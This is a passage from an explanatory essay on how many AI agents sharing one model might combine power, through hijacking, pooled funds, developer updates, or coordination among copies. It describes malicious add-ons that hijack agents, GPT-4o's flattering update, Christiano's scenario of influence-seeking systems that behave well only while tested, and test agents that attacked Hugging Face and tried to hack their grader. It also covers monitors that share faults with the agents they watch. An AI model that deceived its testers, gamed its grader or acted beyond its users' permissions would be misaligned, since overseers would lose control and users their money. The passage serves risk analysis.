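Spira and colleagues report no botnet of this kind in use. The malicious add-ons suggest that attackers are already trying to exploit agents, but they don't show that anyone has brought hijacked agents under one command. The study also doesn't estimate how many people make the kind of request an attacker would need. At a 20% success rate, an attacker would need about 320,000 such requests to take over as many machines as Mirai did in its first 20 hours.

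### Hijacked agents and ordinary agents

The history of botnets shows how fragile the separation between users can be. If an attacker took over the ten million agents with $20 cards, those cards would come much closer to being a single $200 million budget, at least until the banks detected the fraud. But this history doesn't show that sharing a model gives anyone control over users' agents, because an agent that hasn't been hijacked works for its own user, even if ten million others share its model.

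Agents should be easier to fix than cameras. A company that hosts a model or a coding assistant can correct a fault for all its users at once because it controls every copy. Requiring agents to search before they fetch a resource would prevent many of the errors that Spira and colleagues found, and platforms could reserve the false names that models are most likely to generate.

Somebody still has to accept responsibility for the fix, and most of the companies that replied to Spira and colleagues did not. GitHub attributed the risk to the models and the tools built on them. Anthropic said the tools belonged to other companies and referred the question of the model's behaviour to a separate programme, which had not answered when the paper came out. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, and OpenAI said their programmes for rewarding security reports did not cover the problem. Google, though,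 filed a bug with the team responsible, and ClawHub said it was considering reserving risky names. Mirai's victims had a similar problem, since they had not made, sold or owned the cameras used in the attacks.

Agents would probably also leave more evidence. An agent that uses a hosted model sends text to the provider each time it plans a step, so the provider could notice if thousands of unrelated accounts began following the same strange instruction. Nobody could monitor Mirai this way. The provider loses this advantage if the attacker uses the agent only once, to install ordinary malicious software, because later commands can go straight to the computer without passing through the model. The provider would also see nothing from agents whose users run a downloaded model on their own machines.

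## Crowd financing: many small sums under one agreement

People who take part in crowd financing choose to do so, unlike the owners of devices in a botnet. Each gives some money to an organiser, who spends it on a purpose they share. If ten million people each gave $20, the organiser would have a single budget of $200 million. The GameStop buyers never had a shared budget, because each of them kept their own shares and could sell at any time. Pooling money concentrates power more than buying the same shares individually, but it is harder to arrange.

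### Free riders and all-or-nothing pledges

The main obstacle is the free-rider problem, which arises when a group would gain by paying for something together but each member does better by leaving the cost to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes an early description by the philosopher David Hume. In his example, two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail without him, but a thousand people can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

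The economist Mancur Olson developed this idea in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that the problem gets worse as groups grow, so small, tightly organised groups tend to prevail over larger, looser ones. His remedy was to give contributors a private benefit, as when a trade union offers its members cheaper insurance.

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) separates two reasons for not contributing. In the paper's example, a town needs a dike to hold back a flood, and each resident decides whether to help build it. The table shows what one resident gains or loses.

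| Resident's choice | Others don't help | Others help |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't help | 0 | 950 |
| Helps | −100 | 900 |

If the others don't help, the resident's work is wasted. If they do, the resident gains 50 more by staying at home. Refusing is better in both cases, so nobody helps and the town floods.

Under an all-or-nothing pledge, the mayor promises to start work only when enough people have signed up, so nobody's effort can go to waste and the −100 becomes 0. Residents can still gain 50 by leaving the job to others. But if the mayor requires everyone to sign, the 950 also becomes 0, because a single refusal stops the dike from being built. Refusing then gives 0 whatever the others do, while signing gives 900 if everyone else signs.

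This works only if every signature is essential, which makes it fragile in a large group. If each of 1,000 residents independently has a 1% chance of forgetting to sign, the chance that they all sign is about 4 in 100,000. The mayor could ask for only 900 signatures, but then up to 100 people can free ride again. Tabarrok also points out that a resident who expects others to refuse has no reason to sign, and has a reason not to if signing means walking to the town hall.

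His solution is to pay pledgers a bonus if the project fails. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of someone who can pay $80 towards something worth $100 to them. Suppose the project needs everyone's pledge. If all the others pledge, this person gains $20 by pledging too. If any of the others don't, the organiser returns the $80 and adds, say, $5. Refusing gives nothing in either case, so pledging is better whatever the others do.

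The organiser must pay the bonuses if the contract fails, so they need a good idea of what the project is worth to people. Tabarrok works out a case in which the organiser knows only that these values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. In a large group, the most profitable contract then succeeds only about half the time, even if the project costs nothing to produce.

### ConstitutionDAO in November 2021

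ConstitutionDAO was a group formed to buy one of the 13 surviving original copies of the US Constitution at a Sotheby's auction. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, manages its members' money through programs on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. Fortune (2021) reports that the group had raised $3 million by the Monday before the auction and more than $40 million by midday on Thursday, the day of the sale.

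*When Bidders Are DAOs* (2023) puts ConstitutionDAO's final total at roughly $47 million, while CoinDesk's *After Being Foiled by a Billionaire, ConstitutionDAO Faces Lingering Questions* (2021) gives $49.5 million. Donors gave ether, a cryptocurrency whose price fluctuates, which may explain the difference. Blockworks' *ConstitutionDAO Will Shut Down After Raising $49M* gives the number of donors as 17,437.

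Most of the money came from larger donors. CoinDesk reports a median donation of just over $200, so the smaller half of the donors together gave less than $2 million, or about 4% of the total. The other half gave more than $5,000 each on average, and the largest donor gave $4.2 million.

*Hedge fund billionaire wins copy of U.S. Constitution over crypto collective* (Harty, 2021) reports that the bidding lasted eight minutes. Ken Griffin, who runs the hedge fund Citadel, won at $43.2 million, more than twice Sotheby's high estimate of $20 million. ConstitutionDAO had raised more than $43.2 million, but it had to set money aside for auction fees, insurance, storage and transport.

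The group had promised refunds if it lost. This gave donors some protection against wasting their money, but they still had an incentive to free ride, because no $200 donor could think that the purchase depended on their gift. Donors did get a private benefit of the kind Olson recommended, in the form of tokens that would have carried votes on the group's decisions. Some donors also seem to have hoped that the tokens would rise in price.

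The refunds were also incomplete. According to Blockworks, donors spent about $867,000 on network fees to donate, or roughly $50 each. CoinDesk estimated that the fees for donating and then claiming a refund could take well over half of the median donation. Donors therefore still faced part of the risk that a refund is supposed to remove, and the smallest donors were hit hardest.

#### Why a public pool reveals its limit

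The organisers said they would not disclose the exact total until afterwards, but anyone could read the fund's balance on the public ledger. A rival could subtract the likely costs and estimate the group's highest possible bid, whereas a single wealthy buyer can keep their limit secret.

*Liquefaction* (2024), a paper on blockchain privacy, argues that the group's publicly known bidding limit partly explains its narrow defeat, and *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) calls this a distinct disadvantage. The effect is less certain because of the auction's format. Buyers raised their bids in the open, so a rival willing to pay $60 million would have won whether or not he knew the group's limit. Without knowing Griffin's own limit, we can't tell whether keeping the group's limit secret would have changed the result.

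The information would be more valuable in an auction where each buyer makes one secret offer. A rival who knows that a pool can't go above $43 million can offer $43.1 million instead of guessing and perhaps offering $60 million. Knowing the limit could also help a buyer decide whether to enter an auction at all.

A successor group that tried to buy another copy in 2022 used two privacy tools to hide how much it had raised, according to The Block's *ConstitutionDAO2 selling NFTs in fresh bid to buy US Constitution copy* (2022). *Open Problems in DAOs* suggests keeping donations private until the auction is over and then publishing them. But until then, donors would be less able to check what the organisers were doing with the money.

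### The Ukrainian appeals of 2022

On 22 June 2022, the Serhiy Prytula Charity Foundation began raising money to buy three Turkish-made Bayraktar combat drones for Ukraine's armed forces. It had planned to fundraise for seven days but raised 600 million hryvnias, roughly $15 million, in three days, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainians collect UAH 600M in three days for four Bayraktar drones*.

The appeal drew more than 1.3 million payments, so the average was about 460 hryvnias, or less than $12. Kulakova, in *How Ordinary Ukrainians Crowdfunded a Satellite That’s Now Helping Destroy Russian Targets*, describes gifts as small as 10 hryvnias. The number of donors is less certain, as she mentions both tens of thousands and millions.

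Baykar, the drones' manufacturer, then donated three of them. On 18 August, the Prytula foundation announced that it had used the money for a deal with the satellite company ICEYE. The deal gave Ukraine's military intelligence agency full use of one radar satellite already in orbit, along with images from the company's other satellites.

According to the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Results of Using “People’s Satellite” ICEYE* (2024), the Ministry of Defence had requested the satellite. Kulakova says the purchase caused some confusion among people who had expected drones. The foundation and the ministry chose what to buy with the money donors had chosen to give.

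Khomenko reports in *How a Crowdfunded Ukrainian Satellite Became a Nightmare for Russia's War Machine* that the agency had received more than 5,900 radar images through the project by May 2026. The agency says the images helped it find and strike targets worth billions of dollars, but it is a party to the war and outsiders can't easily check its figures.

A separate appeal, the Ukrainian government's Army of Drones campaign, did pay for drones. It raised nearly 200 million hryvnias in three days in July 2022, more than half of it from one entrepreneur, according to UNITED24's *Nearly UAH 200 Million Was Raised in the First 3 Days* (2022). Militarnyi's *Poland raises funds to purchase Bayraktar TB2 for Ukraine* reports that over 200,000 people in Poland gave 22.5 million zlotys to buy Ukraine a Bayraktar drone, an average of about 110 zlotys (some $24) each.

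These appeals raised money despite the free-rider problem. A gift of $12 was very unlikely to decide whether Ukraine got a drone, and Ukrainians who gave nothing would benefit too. But people also care about a cause and about what others think of them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such motives among those that work against free riding. These motives may not keep donations steady. Defence donations through UNITED24, the government's fundraising platform, fell from $75 million in July 2022 to under $12 million in August.

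### What a pool needs besides money

The table compares the two main cases.

| | ConstitutionDAO | Prytula foundation's appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Buy a copy of the Constitution | Buy three combat drones |
| Money raised | $47–49.5 million | About $15 million |
| Contributions | 17,437 donors | Over 1.3 million payments |
| Time | About a week | Three days |
| Who held the money | 13 organisers | The foundation |
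| Outcome | Lost the auction, offered refunds | Received drones free, bought satellite access |

ConstitutionDAO and UNITED24 both started with an aim that many people already shared, and both needed someone to hold the money. ConstitutionDAO required nine of its 13 core members to approve any transfer, Blockworks reports. It still warned donors that the people in charge of the fund could lose their passwords or steal the money, according to Fortune (2021). UNITED24 passes donations to a special account at Ukraine's central bank within three business days.

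The holder also needs a legal way to spend the money. ConstitutionDAO planned to own the document through a limited liability company. The Prytula foundation had to work with the Ministry of Defence to make its purchase useful, since a crowd of private citizens cannot operate a military satellite programme.

Finally, pooling takes time. Three days is fast for raising $15 million but too slow to affect a market crash that lasts a few minutes. The delay also gives rivals, banks and regulators time to notice the pool and respond.

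### How AI agents could make pooling easier

Much of the work of forming a pool is finding people who want the same thing and getting them to commit. Agents could do both with little effort by searching for other users with the same aim, comparing terms and signing conditional pledges, without a celebrity or a week of publicity.

A comment on *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, suggests two ways advanced AI might help. Better predictions of what each agent values would help an organiser set the price and the number of pledges. The organiser in Tabarrok's model has to estimate both. If agents could also read each other's code, each could check that the others would pay if it paid.

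A shared model might also make all-or-nothing pledges less likely to fail. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of refusing, they will almost never all sign if they decide independently, but they will all sign 99% of the time if they are copies that always make the same decision. The same correlation makes a market crash more likely, but here it would help the group reach its goal.

#### The argument from similarity

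Copies might have a reason to cooperate even without a binding pledge. If AI agents make the decisions about the dike, one agent might know that the others are copies that will choose as it does. In that case, either everyone helps and each agent's user gains 900, or nobody helps and each user gains nothing, so the agent seems to have a good reason to help.

The copies don't have to be perfectly alike. Let *q* be the probability that the others, taken as a group, make the same choice as the agent. The expected payoffs are

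helping: 900*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 1,000*q* − 100,

not helping: 950(1 − *q*).

Helping has the higher expected payoff when *q* is above about 0.54, so on this reasoning a modest degree of similarity would be enough.

The main objection is that the agent's choice doesn't cause the other copies to choose anything. Whether or not they help, the agent's user does better if the agent refuses, by 100 in one case and 50 in the other. The agent can predict something about what the others will do from their similarity, but it can't influence them. Decision theorists disagree about which reasoning is right. Evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence about what the copies will do, while causal decision theory counts only the choice's effects.

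Agents that serve different users also have a weaker case for cooperating in this way. One user may have asked for help with a local project, and another may have told the agent to spend as little as possible, so the two copies don't face the same decision. An agent that pays because it expects its copies to pay also risks its user's money. A binding all-or-nothing pledge avoids the dispute between the two theories, since each agent can see that the project will fail if it refuses.

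### Matching by habit and matching on purpose

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler kind of cooperation. It aims to distinguish models that give the same answer because they are similar from models that match on purpose.

In one experiment, 301 people in the United States and 16 language models answered 12 open questions, such as to name a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. In the first version, participants only had to give a valid answer. In the second, they earned a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, and in the third, for giving a different one. The models' reward existed only in their instructions. The first version measures how similar participants' answers are without this incentive, and the other two measure how much participants adjust their answers when rewarded for doing so.

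The table gives the percentage of pairs that chose the same answer. People always had another person as their partner.

| Pair | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, averaged over all pairs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies matched far more often than people did, but much of the gap came from copies being similar to begin with. The reward raised agreement by 14 percentage points among copies and 17 among people.

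This comparison may understate how much copies matched on purpose, because the researchers told models to think thoroughly in the two versions with rewards but not in the first. When they repeated the first version with that instruction, using the 14 models still available, copies agreed only 45% of the time. The same models matched about 73% of the time when rewarded for matching, a difference of 28 points.

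The answers also suggest deliberate matching. Models chose 1 about 6% of the time when they could name any positive number, but 79% of the time when they had to match a partner. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people coordinate in a similar way, by looking for an option that stands out to everyone.

Copies were much worse than people at choosing different answers. The models usually wrote in their reasoning that they should pick something obscure, but copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time. When Ballestero and colleagues had models write a list of up to 100 answers and pick one at random, agreement fell to 12%. For agents that need to spread out, such as those booking a few car chargers, being told to randomise might therefore help more than being told to be different.

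Two further tests are relevant to agents with separate users. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy improved the results by only about two points in each game with a reward. Giving them personas based on the human participants, with different ages, jobs and levels of education, moved the results closer to those of people, but copies still matched more often than people did. Differences between users may therefore make copies less alike without making them as varied as people.

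The results for pairs also imply a minimum level of agreement in large crowds. If two copies match 72% of the time on average, then on average at least 72% of copies must give the most common answer, which is at least 720,000 in a million. They would agree without any contact, unlike the agents in earlier experiments that converged by seeing each other's choices.

### From matching answers to moving money

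The matching game has no free-rider problem. Both players gain from a match, naming a letter requires no sacrifice, and neither player can benefit by leaving the burden to the other. The results therefore don't show whether copies would cooperate on something like the dike, where each can do better by refusing to contribute.

A pool would also require agents to agree on an aim, an amount, a recipient and a date. If two copies had an independent 72% chance of matching on each, they would match on all four only 27% of the time. The recipient would need to be a real person or organisation with an account, which means a bank or a court could identify them.

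Above all, the money belongs to the users. An agent that sent $20 to a stranger because it expected its copies to do the same would be acting outside its instructions. Card limits and approval requests would stop some of these payments, and users could dispute others once they saw them. The experiments did not test whether a model would ignore its user's wishes to match its copies.

Users could, however, pool their money without meaning to by giving their agents permission to spend it in advance. If a million people told their agents to give $5 a month to whichever charity does the most good, and 40% of the agents picked the same one, it would receive $2 million a month. Each user would have agreed to their own gift, probably without knowing where everyone else's money was going.

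## Who holds the combined power

A crowd of agents can move a market or swamp a public office, but it gives someone power only if someone steers it. When many separate users run agents on one model, the users themselves, an attacker, the developer or the model could be steering. It is also possible that nobody is and the result is an accident.

### Users and attackers

Users can control their combined power only if they organise, since each of them directs a single agent. Organising also gives much of that power to the organisers. For example, the Prytula foundation raised money for drones and spent it on satellite access.

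Users have some power over the developer without organising, because they can leave. If one in ten of ten million subscribers cancelled a $20 monthly plan, the developer would lose $20 million a month. But they would all need to see a reason to leave, and a small change in how their agents choose between products might not give them one.

An attacker can steer other people's agents for as long as a flaw the agents share remains unfixed. The false resource names that different models tend to invent are one such flaw. Trout and colleagues describe others, including a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next. So far, attacks on a weakness common to all agents have only been demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues think the speed of AI development reduces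 the risk, because companies rebuild large parts of their software every few months and old flaws disappear. But an attacker might need only an hour to empty ten million prepaid cards.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

A developer can change every copy of a model that it hosts, without having to exploit a flaw. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

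ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them would have used it that weekend. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update, and users who noticed a friendlier tone on Saturday had no notice explaining it.

OpenAI made the model more flattering by accident. Developers train models partly with reward signals, which are scores that make highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

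A user who clicked thumbs-up on a pleasing answer was rating only that answer, but OpenAI combined many such clicks into a change that reached everyone. The users' small actions added up to an outcome that neither they nor the company chose.

OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went with the users' reaction, which it later called the wrong decision. A trial of this kind shows whether people like the answers they get, but it is much less likely to show what happens when hundreds of millions of people get the same encouragement to act on impulse.

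The reversal is a better example of steering than the original update. OpenAI decided that the model should flatter people less, and by Tuesday it had changed the model for everybody. The original update is a poor example because, although it reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days, it had an effect OpenAI did not want.

#### What a developer could do with agents

In April 2025, a person usually decided whether to act on the model's advice. An update to agents could directly change what they do, as when a new version of Gemini shifted purchases from some products to others in a mock shop.

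Suppose ten million agents each spend $20 a month, and the developer releases an update that raises one retailer's share of their purchases from 20% to 25%. The retailer gains $10 million a month, while the average user redirects $1, too little for any household to notice. Detecting the change reliably would require comparing about 1,100 purchases from before the update with 1,100 from after it. A researcher with access to both versions could run that many test purchases fairly easily, so the developer could not count on keeping the change secret.

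The developer also cannot change copies that people have downloaded, and it has to answer to courts, customers and its own staff. As a further check, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Evaluators with this access might have supported the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o, if anyone had thought to look for flattery.

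### Losses that reach many policyholders at once

Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the danger that one cause will lead many policyholders to claim at once. Trout and colleagues (July 2026) cite the GPT-4o update as an example of how an undesirable change at one provider can spread to everyone who depends on it. They divide the causes into single points of failure, correlation (the same outside trigger harms separate users) and systemic risk (harm comes from agents' effects on one another). The table uses their classes and adds a column on who might be able to steer each one.

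| Cause of the losses | Class | Who might steer it |
|---|---|---|
| Outage or break-in at a cloud company | Single point of failure | The cloud company or an attacker |
| Fault in a widely used application | Single point of failure | The application's developer or an attacker |
| Bad update to a foundation model | Single point of failure | The model's developer |
| Weakness common to all agents | Correlation | An attacker |
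| Court ruling that widens liability | Correlation | A court, which decides who pays but not what agents do |
| Unexpected interactions among agents | Systemic risk | Nobody |

Cloud companies belong on the list because three of them supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on. Two products that use different models may still depend on the same data centres.

Trout and colleagues identify two things that reduce the impact when a model provider fails. Each provider runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup model from another provider.

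A backup model helps most with outages. ChatGPT kept answering throughout the April weekend, so an application set to switch only when its first model stopped working would not have switched. If thousands of applications switched to the same backup at once, they might overload it. Trout and colleagues suggest common rules for spreading the redirected demand across providers, and circuit breakers that would slow agents down across the whole economy.

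For now, insurers mostly avoid the risk by excluding large outages at model providers from their policies and limiting cover to tens of millions of dollars. The exclusions leave those losses with policyholders, who may be small businesses with no way to check the model they rely on.

Trout and colleagues estimate that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers and investors suddenly withdrew. They compare this to the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the market for terrorism insurance collapsed and large construction projects stopped. The estimate describes a worst case, and no AI failure has caused losses near that size. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in a larger market for AI insurance.

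### From Christiano's correlated failure to Amodei's swarm

The model would hold the combined power if its copies pursued a common aim using the permissions their users had given them. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), described a route to something similar in *What failure looks like* (2019), before AI agents were widely used.

1. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well.
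2. A system that aims to gain influence would score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that do their jobs well.
3. Testing may not reveal this aim, since a system that seeks influence has every reason to behave well during tests.
4. People hand more work to automated systems, until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together.
5. At that point, influence-seeking systems no longer gain by behaving well. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few of them to fail, which disrupts the conditions that others depend on and makes more of them fail.

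Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. He thinks it differs from an ordinary disaster because the systems would still be there afterwards and might be too sophisticated to remove.

The argument depends heavily on step 2, and Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He also offers some hope that, because training changes a model gradually, it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any version is sophisticated enough to gain from pretending.

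Christiano's systems do not have to share a model. Sharing one would make the risk more extreme without changing its average size. Suppose training has a 5% chance of giving any model this aim. If society relies equally on a hundred unrelated models, about five will probably have it, and the other 95 can help contain them. If everyone relies on one model, there is a 5% chance that every copy has the aim, and otherwise none does.

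#### The Hugging Face incident

Seven years later, in his September 2026 essay, Amodei described how agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He writes that they acted as a devoted collective, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificing themselves for the group's success and trying to hack the system that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

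Security specialists disagree about whether AI agents could take over the internet. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify considers a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel calls the idea far-fetched. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel responds that agents would not need to reach everything, because breaking into a few widely used software suppliers would have effects around the world.

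The swarm in Amodei's warning also differs from a crowd of small users. OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, during a hacking test for which it had turned off their safety filters. The Hacker News' *Thousands of OpenAI Agents Quietly Turned an Abandoned Wiki Into Their Coordination* (2026) describes a separate episode, in which agents pooled answers on an old German wiki and identified themselves as OpenAI's. They too seem to have had one operator, so this isn't a case of different parties' agents combining.

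### Could copies that serve strangers act together?

Copies of a model that work for different users might be able to coordinate without communicating, although they normally have no shared memory and it is hard to see how they could agree on a plan. In an experiment that rewarded matching answers, copies of one model matched 72% of the time without any contact. In Christiano's account, a public event such as a war could also serve as a signal for copies to coordinate around.

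Naming the same city is still far easier than carrying out a secret plan, and large numbers make secrecy harder. If each of a million copies had a 1 in 100,000 chance each month of acting too early, about ten would do so every month, and the chance that none did would be roughly 1 in 22,000. Christiano would reply that early failures may not be enough of a warning. If people fix each small failure as it appears, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to act.

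Narrow permissions are a stronger obstacle. An agent that can spend $20 and read one inbox cannot shut down a power station, and ten million such agents can't either unless they break into something. If they can break in, the number of users no longer matters much, because a single company's agents could do the same. If they can't, they are limited to the sum of their users' permissions, such as $200 million of spending or ten million complaints. That total could still do serious harm in the wrong place, and it would grow as people let agents do more, the trend Christiano's fourth step describes.

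Defenders can use the same models, and Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. But a monitor that runs on the same model as the agents it watches may share their faults, and adding more monitors doesn't help if they always miss the same harmful actions. Dung and Mai (2025) argue that layers of protection help only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances.

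Christiano raises the deeper problem that an automated monitor could itself come to seek influence. Monitoring with a different model, or with a simple rule such as a spending limit, would reduce both dangers. Different models share many mistakes, so the rule may be more dependable.

#### The off switch

The provider can also shut off every copy it hosts. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that this is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider has no such control over open models that people download and run themselves, but Lee points out that an attacker who uses them still has to pay for computing. Anthropic has seen malicious users move to open models after its safeguards stopped them.

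The cost of computing would limit copies less if they acted through ordinary users' accounts, because the users already pay for it. But those copies mostly run on the provider's machines, where the provider can stop them.

An off switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time. OpenAI needed about two days after releasing its update to conclude that it had gone wrong, and another day to restore the old version. It made the switch back slowly to keep the service stable, and could presumably act faster in an emergency. Even that might be too slow, since the worst of the 2010 Flash Crash took less than five minutes.

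Shutting off a popular model would also hurt everyone who relies on it. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. He argued that people would then have no other way to get the work done, and that the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Nothing close to this is true today. A household whose agent renews its insurance would find losing the agent for a week only a nuisance. As long as users depend this little on their agents, the provider's control over the copies will exceed any control the copies have over others.

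### When nobody steers

The portfolio insurers of 1987 had no leader, but their selling helped crash the market. AI systems have produced at least one small feedback loop of this sort. Trout and colleagues describe how, in early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat prompted it to play an evil character and posted the results online. Bing Chat then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again. Thousands of separate people could contribute to this loop for fun, and none of them controlled it.

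Trout and colleagues think that no more than fifty people worldwide study interactions among agents full-time. They say that, with so little research, it is too early to estimate how often these interactions will cause serious losses or how large those losses might be.

An accident of this kind could also happen slowly. The first half of Christiano's 2019 essay describes a version in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure. For example, police forces might reduce complaints by discouraging people from making them. People would try to correct such problems, but they would be working against millions of systems that each pursue a simple goal. The overall direction could become very hard to change, even though no person or model had chosen it.

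### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that greater capability does not lead more or less automatically to control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly without controlling it. They distinguish between inventing methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Each stage can only move so fast, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades. They expect people and organisations to stay in control throughout and to spend a growing part of their work supervising AI.

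Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when the three announced a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but they think the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on the models. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but the drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. They criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics for assuming that a superintelligent system would easily overcome such obstacles.

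On this view, ten million agents have only the power that banks, courts, shops and other institutions allow them. A payment needs a bank to process it, and an appeal needs an official to decide it. For example, brokers cut off a crowd of customers within hours by stopping them from buying GameStop shares.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about speed limits is weaker for updates than for adoption. It may take years for people to trust agents with their money, but once they do, a developer can change how all those agents behave in a day or two. By April 2025, 500 million people were already using ChatGPT each week, so the limits could no longer slow their adoption of it.

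Institutions can also be the first to fail. An office that decides 25,000 tax appeals a year limits what agents can achieve, but only by making most appellants wait, and that wait is itself the harm. Kapoor and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform.

They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, which means society cannot rely on a few developers to control every copy. They therefore want much more work on resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover from them, which they call the most neglected defence. For services that many small users share, that could mean spare capacity, limits on their combined traffic, and staff who can keep essential work going while a provider restores an earlier model.
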